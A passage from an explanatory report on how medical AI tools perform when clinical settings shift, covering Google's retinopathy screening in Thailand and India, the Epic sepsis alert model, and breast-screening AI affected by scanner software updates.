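| Total | 321 | 117 |

The disease would account for 120 hospital referrals, fewer than the refusals alone. Refusals also outnumber false alarms by seven to one, but the accuracy study measured false alarms and excluded refusals. About 6% of Thai patients with diabetes, or 60 in 1,000, have retinopathy that immediately threatens their sight, which is less than a third of the number refused.

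Needless referrals also burden the doctors. If the ministry met its target of screening 60% of 4.5 million people a year, the 176 needless referrals per 1,000 would add up to about 475,000 a year, more than 300 for each eye doctor in the country. Patients with serious disease would have to wait behind people who didn't need a referral.

When a clinic refers anyone with a refused photograph, the share of patients affected depends on how refusals are spread among them. If each eye's photograph had an independent 20% chance of being refused, 36% of patients would have at least one refusal (1 − 0.8²). But two eyes photographed in the same room by the same nurse usually have similar problems, so the real share would lie between 20% and 36%.

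Referring these patients was still a reasonable rule for a team worried about blindness. About 12 of the 200 refused patients would have sight-threatening disease, and the clinic would miss them all if it sent the 200 home. The software would miss about three among the other 800 patients. The refused patients may also be sicker than average, because older patients more often have cataracts that cloud the photograph.

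During the study, Beede's team found a better rule for the photographs that the software refused. Eye specialists began to review each one with the patient's medical records, and referred the patient only if that seemed necessary. This saves many trips, but some patients again have to wait for a specialist's answer, a delay the software was meant to remove.

### What a few days of visits could have shown

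Google could have learned most of this before the study began by sending two people to spend a couple of days at each of three clinics. They could have taken 50 patients' photographs at each clinic, with the nurses' usual camera and lighting, and run them through the software. If the true refusal rate was 20%, a sample of 150 would usually give a rate between 14% and 26%. Three clinics can give only a rough national estimate, because the rate depends so much on the room. But even a 14% rate would have meant more referrals for refusals than for the disease.

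They could also have timed an upload on the clinic's connection and asked the nurses what patients have to do when referred to a specialist. The nurses' answers would have revealed the distances, the lost wages and probably their own reluctance to refer people. These questions take little effort to answer, but a team that tests a network on stored images does not need to ask them.

A short visit could not have replaced the large accuracy study. Among 150 patients, only about nine would have sight-threatening disease, far too few to measure sensitivity. Researchers would also have learned little about how nurses' habits change after the system has been rejecting their photographs for months.

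Google sent researchers to the clinics and published what they found. Beede and colleagues recommend fieldwork both before and alongside accuracy studies, so that developers discover such problems before widespread deployment. In Thailand, specialists checked the software throughout, and the team changed the rule on refusals during the study. Waymo, by comparison, learned of its cars' trouble with school buses when its fleet was already carrying passengers.

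### Results and use since 2020

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a prospective study, which tested the software on new patients as they arrived. The study ran at nine Thai primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020, so it overlapped with the fieldwork and is probably the accuracy study that Beede's team accompanied. Regional retina specialists also read every photograph as a safety measure.

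| Sight-threatening disease | Software | Retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |

Among 1,000 patients, 60 of whom have the disease, the software would miss about five cases and the specialists about nine. The early trouble in the clinics therefore does not show that the network read acceptable photographs badly. Of the 7,651 patients in the analysis, 2,412 (31.5%) got a referral for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight. This is close to the 32% in the worked example, though the reasons for referral differ slightly.

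*Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a commentary on this study, called several of the software's advantages "implied but unproven", including the idea that patients who get an immediate result are more likely to go to the hospital. It also pointed out that slow internet and camera problems had no validated solutions, and that a referral is of little use if no specialist is available.

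Better evidence on attendance came in October 2026, when the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine reported a trial in which people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist follow-up (*AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*). The trial supports immediate screening results in general, but it didn't test Google's software. There is less evidence on refusals. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a 2025 review, found that its studies lacked data on ungradable images, and it cites an earlier review in which about 31 studies had excluded such images from their results.

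The most detailed figures on Google's software in routine use come from southern India, where it had screened more than 600,000 people. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant, Singh and colleagues had American eye doctors grade a random sample of 4,537 photographs taken at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. On gradable photographs, the software had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or worse retinopathy. It graded four such cases too low, but still high enough for a referral, so it missed none. The sample had fewer than 150 such cases, so the true share missed could still be as high as about 2%.

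The software rejected 20.9% of the photographs, about the same share as in Thailand years earlier. Staff in India could take up to three photographs of each eye and then use drops to widen the pupil. The sample may include photographs that staff later retook, so fewer than 20.9% of patients may have left without a grade.

The doctors considered only 596 of the photographs ungradable, while the software rejected 947, so the doctors could read at least 351 (37%) of those it rejected. If the same held in Thailand, having specialists review the 200 rejected photographs in the worked example would spare at least 65 patients the trip. Google had set a strict quality threshold to protect the accuracy of the grades, but Brant and colleagues note that each institution could choose its own. A clinic 100 kilometers from the nearest eye doctor might reasonably accept somewhat worse photographs than a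 clinic inside a hospital.

Age was a strong predictor of rejection. The software rejected 32.5% of photographs of people over 60 and 14.9% of the rest. A screening program can plan for this before it opens, for example by giving older patients eye drops from the start or by booking a specialist to read their photographs that day. The Thai patients in the two accuracy studies averaged about 60, five years older than the Indian patients, so planners could expect more rejections in Thailand, all else being equal.

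Google licensed the software in October 2024 to companies in India and to Perceptra in Thailand. The Thai plan is to screen about one million people in underserved communities over ten years, according to The Nation's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025). Hassidim and Chou (2026) write in *Google Research at The Check Up* that by March 2026 the software had done more than one million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia, with results in as little as two minutes, but they give no refusal rate. Thailand's health ministry and the drug company Bayer plan an AI retinal screening program for four million people, the Thai news site Sanook reported in November 2026. Whichever software that program uses, a refusal rate of 20% would leave 800,000 people needing another photograph, a specialist's reading or a trip to the hospital.

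## The Epic sepsis model in hospitals that had not tested it

Google checked its eye-screening software on photographs from every Thai health region before clinics used it. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis alarm without comparable evidence from outside the company.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in deaths. But early sepsis is easy to miss because fever and a fast pulse have many other causes.

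### From a health record to an alert

Epic Systems sells the health-record software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that reads each patient's record every 15 or 20 minutes and computes a sepsis score from 0 to 100. When the score reaches a threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

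The original model is a logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method than a deep network. It estimates a patient's risk as

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ)),

where each x is an item from the record, such as the patient's temperature, and each b is a fixed weight. Epic fitted the weights to about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hospitals across the country then used the same weights.

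The Epic sepsis model is still the standard example of domain shift in clinical software, partly because it is probably, as Dutta and colleagues say, the most widely used machine-learning model in health care. Like a deep network, it can fail on patients or record-keeping practices that its training data did not include.

### What Michigan found

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's information sheet. The figures below are calculated from the published counts for a threshold of 6.

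| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases and still raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Staff who checked each patient once, at the first alert, would examine about eight patients for every case they found. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gave this figure as 15, but the counts above support eight. If staff instead checked every time the score was above the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 checks per case.

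Many of the correct alerts were also of little use, because doctors were already treating the patient. Of the 843 patients the model correctly flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so it raised 38 alerts for each patient it might have helped. About 60% of the patients it missed got timely antibiotics anyway. In total, doctors treated roughly 870 patients late, and the model flagged about a fifth of them.

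Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. It said attending doctors and nurses would use a higher threshold and get fewer false alarms. Epic also pointed to the 183 patients whom staff "might have missed" without the model.

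The second point is fair, since 183 earlier treatments could justify a lot of checking. The first doesn't excuse the model's performance. The model missed 67% of cases at Michigan's threshold, which was within the range Epic recommended, and would have missed more at a higher one. The AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold.

### Predicting sepsis or following the doctors

Part of the disagreement was about when sepsis begins. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan study used criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, based on signs of infection and failing organs. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said Epic's definition was of little value to hospitals or patients, though its analysis was not wrong.

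Epic's definition of sepsis made it possible for the model to use doctors' suspicions as a shortcut. Doctors who suspect sepsis order antibiotics, a blood culture (a test for bacteria) or a measurement of lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen. These orders go into the record, and the model's inputs included antibiotics. A model can predict sepsis well from such orders, but the doctors who placed them already suspect sepsis and don't need the alert.

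Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They analyzed 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, using each patient's highest score up to each of three points in time.

| Scores counted | AUC | Cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the patient left | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
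| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order suggesting sepsis, if that came earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had acted, the model did no better than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had already acted by placing an order before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

The shortcut explains only part of the drop, because the record also contains fewer measurements early in a stay, which would hurt any model. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' scores and patient history but no orders. The comparison model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the last two moments, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So more than half of Epic's drop could come from having less data, and the rest suggests that Epic's model relied on doctors' suspicions.

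The model scored 0.87 at Michigan when counted over the whole stay, which is at least as good as Epic had advertised. Most of the gap between Epic's figures and the 0.63 reported in 2021 may therefore come from timing and definitions rather than anything unusual about Michigan's patients.

Comparisons between hospitals give better evidence of domain shift. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a study of some 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments in Texas, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

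Michigan's software had already computed and stored the scores, so the researchers only had to extract them and compare them with what happened to the patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Michigan had eight sepsis cases a day, so about two weeks of stays would have included 100. If the true AUC is 0.63, the AUC measured in a sample that size would usually fall between 0.58 and 0.68, clearly below Epic's lowest figure of 0.76.

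### The pandemic

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan switched the alerts off because nurses reported too many of them. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the excess to domain shift. COVID-19 causes fever without bacterial infection, so the relationship between fever and bacterial infection was no longer the same as in the training data, which makes this a concept shift.

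The increase also occurred outside Michigan. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

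Hospitals had canceled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This explains only part of the rise in the share. Even if none of the absent patients would have caused an alert, the share would have reached only 14% (953 out of 6,634). The other 410 alerts a day came from new patients or from higher scores.

The study did not measure accuracy, so nobody knows how many of those alerts were wrong. More than a quarter of the COVID-19 patients in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so many of the alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger. They could still be unhelpful, since they prompted staff to treat a bacterial infection that many of these patients did not have. Kamran and colleagues cite research in which the model's AUC was similar in patients with and without COVID-19. This is consistent with a large increase in alerts, because adding five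 points to every score would leave the AUC unchanged but put many more patients over the threshold.

Hospitals had no COVID-19 patients to test the model on in 2019, but they could have tested it on stored records of influenza patients, who also arrive with fevers that antibiotics don't treat. A high alert rate among those patients would have been a warning. Hospitals could also have spotted the change sooner by counting alerts, which doesn't require finding out which ones are right. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert rose from 11% in the second week of the pandemic to 15% in the third. But a rise like this can mean either that the model is failing or that patients are sicker. Researchers are working on methods to distinguish the two. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes one that raises an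 alarm when plausible variants of a model disagree unusually often.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones, so it is still not a deep network. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires both suspected infection and worsening organ function. Hospitals can also adjust it using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

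*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, each of which had adjusted it to local data. The study set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
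| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version performed better than the original at every site. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also depends much less on doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by about 0.02 at each site when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order.

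Two features of the study could make the model look better than it is. The alerts were live, so they could prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which count toward the Sepsis-3 definition of a case. This effect was probably small, because the overall rate of sepsis did not change at any site after the new version arrived. The study also left out patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share caught there from 60% to 42%, though an alert would have added little for patients whom doctors were already treating.

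One hospital can't simply copy another's alert threshold. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three. The model also did better at sites where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing, and worse at large referral hospitals, where sepsis more often begins during a long, complicated stay.

Even at a single hospital, the result depends on how researchers score the model's predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version without local adjustment on 31,951 visits to three hospitals around Boston. When judged by each patient's highest score, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When judged hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it had an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true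 one. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences. The per-patient method makes the model look better because most patients without sepsis leave within hours, which gives the model little time to raise a false alarm about them.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for some hours to reduce the burden on staff, but a false alarm early in a stay can then mute a correct one later the same day. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53.

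### Whether alerts save patients

A model with a good AUC doesn't necessarily help patients, because staff still have to notice the alert, believe it and treat the patient sooner than they otherwise would. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which Epic's original model did not lead to patients getting antibiotics any sooner. Epic has cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis.

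Two other tools have stronger results. One, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), ran at several hospitals in a study of more than 590,000 patient visits. The 2025 review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. But clinicians choose which alerts to answer quickly, and the patients in the two groups may differ in ways that affect survival.

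COMPOSER does use deep learning. Another review, *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, reports that after an emergency department introduced it with alerts to nurses, deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points and staff followed the recommended treatment steps more often. Comparing results before and after the introduction avoids the problem of doctors choosing which alerts to answer, but other changes at the same time could have contributed to the improvement. Neither study assigned patients at random, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The results also come from hospitals with their own routines for responding to alerts, and a hospital that buys only the software may not get the same benefit.

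### Running the model silently first

Finlayson and colleagues recommend that a hospital run a model silently before using it in a new setting. The software computes scores for real patients as they arrive, but staff don't see them. After a few weeks, analysts compare the scores with the patients' outcomes. This is much easier for sepsis than for cancer screening, because the outcome is usually in the record within days. Hiding the scores also keeps alerts from influencing the treatment that is later used to define a case of sepsis.

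Dutta and colleagues trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 250,000 earlier visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They then ran it silently for five and a half months on 198,494 new visits. They checked their automated method of identifying sepsis against 35 patient records.

Analysts testing a sepsis model first have to decide what counts as sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the same patients included 5,832 cases under the Sepsis-3 definition, 3,881 under a public-health definition and 2,366 under Medicare's, with AUCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. Analysts also have to decide which of the model's scores to count. Depending on that choice, a silent trial of Epic's original model at Michigan could have produced an AUC of 0.87, 0.62 or 0.47. Only the last would have shown whether the alerts could help doctors who had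 not yet suspected sepsis.

They should then test the model separately on different kinds of patients. Two-thirds of the Massachusetts visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Tuttle and colleagues found a similar weakness in patients over 69, who made up more than half of the sepsis cases. The AUC in this group was 0.75, and 32% of those without sepsis would have set off an alert.

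The hospital can now choose a threshold by weighing the cases caught against the time nurses need to check the alerts. At a threshold of 9, the Massachusetts model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases and flagged 19% of the other patients. In 1,000 visits, that means about 24 correct alerts and 187 false ones. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check each alert, nurses work 35 hours to find 24 patients, including some whose sepsis doctors have already recognized. The hospital should confirm its chosen threshold on later patients.

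The precision of the trial depends much more on the number of sepsis cases than on the number of patients. If a model catches a share s of n cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). The table assumes that the model catches 60% of cases and that 3.3% of visits involve sepsis, as in the Boston study.

| Sepsis cases | Margin of error | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | 1,500 |
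| 100 | ±10 points | 3,000 |
| 400 | ±5 points | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 30,000 |

A hundred cases are enough to show that a model catches only 33% of them when the hospital expects 60%. The hospital needs several hundred to choose between two similar thresholds, and at least a hundred from each patient group it wants to judge separately. In the Boston study, there were only 54 cases in patients under 34, so the AUC for that group could be anywhere between 0.82 and 0.92. Dutta and colleagues calculated the minimum size of their trial in advance, which protects against stopping as soon as the results look good.

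The three Boston hospitals together had 100 cases in about a week and 400 in a month. Two small hospitals in the Massachusetts group, both classed by Medicare as critical access hospitals, had 102 cases between them in five and a half months, so one of them alone would need more than three years to collect 400. Such a hospital could instead run the model on several years of stored records, if Epic's software allows it and the records show what was known at each hour. It could also pool its results with those of similar small hospitals, but not with those of a referral hospital in the city, where the patients and the right threshold are probably different.

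## Breast-screening AI: a randomized trial and a change of scanner software

Breast-screening AI has stronger evidence of benefit than the sepsis alerts, because researchers have tested it in a randomized trial. In that trial of almost 106,000 women in Sweden, radiologists who used AI found more cancers than those who did not. But a trial like this can't show what happens when a clinic later updates the software on its X-ray machines. In Aberdeen, one such update roughly tripled the share of women that a different AI system flagged.

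### What the Swedish trial found

European screening programs usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and call the woman back for further tests if they find something suspicious. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this routine with AI-supported reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned women at four Swedish sites to one of the two methods. In the AI group, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked by the software.

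The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
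| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI support cut the number of readings by 44%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a 2025 review, reports that about 90% of mammograms in the AI group went to a single radiologist. If the other 10% went to two, each mammogram had 1.1 readings on average instead of two, a 45% reduction that fits the earlier analysis.

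The 12% drop in interval cancers is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 versus 59), but Gommers and colleagues report this difference without a statistical test.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance differences between the groups, about 65 of the extra cancers would otherwise have stayed undetected for at least two years, since any that came to light sooner would have counted as interval cancers. Radiologists might have found some of them at the next screening, when they were larger. Others might never have caused symptoms, and treating those does the patient no good. *AI-mammography finds more interval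 cancers, cuts workload* reports that Kristina Lång, who led the trial, and her team plan to study the next screening round, which should help to distinguish these two kinds of cancer.

### What randomization leaves open

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so the trial is strong evidence that AI-supported reading caused the increase in cancers detected. But it compared the two methods only under the conditions at those four sites. The women all lived in Sweden, the radiologists had moderate to high experience, and the trial covered one type of mammography machine and one AI system.

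A trial's published result is also an average over its whole duration. If the share of cancers found at screening had been 86% before a machine update and 75% after it, with equal numbers of cancers in each period, the published figure would still have been 80.5%. Nothing suggests that this happened in Sweden, but the published average does not rule it out.

Studies in other countries make it less likely that the benefit is limited to Sweden. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar call-back rate. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI-assisted reading began, and call-backs fell by about a fifth. In a Korean single-reader program, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.01 without, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review. The German and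 Danish studies did not assign women at random, so differences between the women may explain part of the gains. The Korean study avoided this problem by comparing readings of the same mammograms with and without AI.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screenings and found no overall change in detection or call-backs. The studies used AI in several ways, including replacing a radiologist, where finding the same number of cancers with less work counts as a success. The 2026 review calculated a pooled figure for three trials but advised against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

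The software also changes. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the Swedish trial used Transpara 1.7.0. By the time the full results appeared, version 2.1 had been available to clinics for more than a year. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The table shows how many cancers got the top risk score of 10.

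| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists had found at screening (737) | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |

The new version gave a score of 10 to almost the same share of all examinations (10.7% instead of 10.1%), so it is probably better overall. But the improvement was in cancers that radiologists had already found without AI. Among the interval cancers, 23 moved up to a score of 10 and 24 moved down from it. The new version may well match or outperform the old one in a Swedish clinic, but the trial did not test it.

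### A software update in Aberdeen

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested another AI system, Mia, on 10,889 women in Aberdeen. Radiologists took a second look at women whom Mia flagged but routine reading had not, and they found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 from routine screening. During the study, the clinic paused all changes to the hardware and software of its mammography machines. This was sensible, but it meant that the study could not reveal how Mia would respond to such a change.

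The team paused because of an earlier study, published in 2023, in which they had run an older version of Mia on 55,916 stored examinations from the same screening service. The service's five machines were all Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Mia's developers had used images from an older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated Mia on this one. At the maker's preset threshold, Mia flagged 47.7% of the women, while the service had called back 5.0%.

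Mia could still tell cancers from healthy breasts, with an AUC of 0.95, but its scores were too high for the threshold, so its sensitivity was 97.3% and its specificity only 52.7%. The maker used some of the examinations to set a new threshold for the site. The researchers then plotted each machine's call-back rate by month and found a sudden jump, at different times on different machines. Mia had not changed, but the information stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an update of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

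| Monthly call-back rate | Old machine software | New machine software |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The cause was easy to find because the machines were updated at different times. A real rise in cancer would have affected all the machines at about the same time and raised the human readers' call-back rate too. The study used stored images, so the jump in Mia's flagging rate led to no unnecessary tests. In live use, the rate would have gone from about one woman in ten to about three in ten, with no sign of an error in any single result.

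With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia flagged 13.0% of women and caught 277 of 303 cancers. The first human reader called back 5.4% of women and caught 261 of the cancers. Mia's flagging rate was still above the 9% limit in British standards, so it would work better alongside human readers than in place of them.

### When the scores fall instead

A clinic would soon notice if its AI flagged three times as many women, but a drop in scores is harder to spot. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms from GE and Philips machines. They set each system's threshold on images from one maker and applied it to images from the other.

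| Threshold set on / used on | Change in cancers detected | Change in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GE / Philips | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Philips / GE | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |

In the second case, the clinic would have fewer false alarms and might take this for an improvement. It would learn of the missed cancers only when women developed symptoms or came back for their next screening.

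The harm also depends on how the clinic uses the score. Under the Swedish trial's method, a rise in scores would send more mammograms to two radiologists, which takes more time but is safe. A fall would send more mammograms with cancer to only one radiologist, who might be reassured by the low score.

### Matching the new scores to the old

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, proposed a repair that needs no diagnoses. Several of them worked at Kheiron, the company that developed Mia. The method assumes that a new machine or an update moves the scores up or down but leaves their ranking of patients about as good as before. It has three steps:

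1. Collect the scores of a reference group from the old machine and of a recent group from the new one. For each group, calculate F(s), the share of scores at or below s.
2. Find the old score that has the same rank as each new score. If 90% of new scores are below 0.7 and 90% of old scores were below 0.5, a new 0.7 becomes 0.5. In symbols, the corrected score is F_old⁻¹(F_new(s)).
3. Convert every later score from the new machine in this way and keep the old threshold.

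The team trained its own network, set the threshold on images from Hologic machines so that sensitivity and specificity were equal, and tested the network on images from three other makes. On images from IMS Giotto machines in Hungary, sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.30. After the correction they added up to 1.65, or about 83% each if they were equal. On Siemens and GE images, the sum barely changed, but the correction largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity. The correction can't raise the AUC because it leaves the patients' scores in the same order.

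Mammograms from about 250 women screened on the new machine were enough for the repair, and 500 gave stable, nearly optimal results. Many screening sites see that many women within days. When a simulated software update sharpened the images, the method quickly corrected the scores using only the previous two weeks of examinations.

An invented example shows when this works. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the AI flags 9 of them along with 91 healthy women. Suppose also that the scores of women with cancer and the scores of healthy women each follow a bell curve. A scanner software update then raises all the AI's scores. Later, with the scanner back on its original software, the clinic begins to see women with symptoms, and 100 in every 1,000 have cancer.

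| Per 1,000 women | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 9 | 91 | 1 |
| Images changed, scores not corrected | 10 | 290 | 0 |
| Images changed, scores corrected | 9 | 91 | 1 |
| More cancer, scores not corrected | 90 | 83 | 10 |
| More cancer, scores corrected | 75 | 25 | 25 |

The correction always brings the number of flagged women back to 100. When only the images have changed, those are the same 100 women as before. When more women have cancer, the AI should flag 173, but the correction lowers the scores as if the rise were an error, and the AI misses 25 cancers instead of 10.

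In routine screening, this danger is smaller than the table suggests. If the number of women with cancer doubled from 10 to 20 per 1,000, the correction would reduce sensitivity only from 90% to 89%, because nearly all the scores would still come from healthy women. Changes among the healthy women could matter more. When Schurz and colleagues set the threshold using only women in their forties and applied it to all ages, false alarms rose by 130% to 232%. A clinic that starts inviting younger women could therefore see its scores shift even if its machines haven't changed.

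Roschewitz and colleagues state these limits. If the clinic knows the new share of women with cancer, it can choose a reference group with the same share, and the method works again. If it doesn't know why the scores changed, it should investigate before correcting them. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so staff can look for other causes. Manufacturers would also have to agree with regulators in advance on any automatic change to an approved device.

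The update would cause a worse problem if it made cancers harder to distinguish from healthy tissue. The correction can't fix this and could hide it, because the AI would still flag the usual number of women, but fewer of them would have cancer. There would be no jump in call-backs like the one that exposed the problem in Aberdeen. A clinic that uses the correction therefore also needs to keep monitoring the uncorrected scores.

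### Several changes at once in London

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 British examinations, mostly from 2015 and 2016. The system flagged 6.3% of women imaged on Hologic's older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of women imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions. The team then ran it silently at 12 London sites from November 2023 to February 2024, starting with thresholds based on the earlier data.

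After about two weeks, the AI was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers were calling back 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had wanted the AI's rates to stay within two percentage points of the readers' rates, so they raised its thresholds. The AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, which met the target at the first service but not at the second, where the human readers called back 4.7%.

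The new machines were only one possible cause. Human readers had become more selective since 2016, and cancer was more common in the weeks after the adjustment than before. Rates also varied considerably from week to week. Comparing the AI with human readers of the same mammograms helps, because a real rise in cancer should affect both. The comparison is less reliable if the readers' habits are changing. The silent run included only 73 cancers, too few to show whether the new thresholds made the AI miss more.

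### Testing an update before patients are affected

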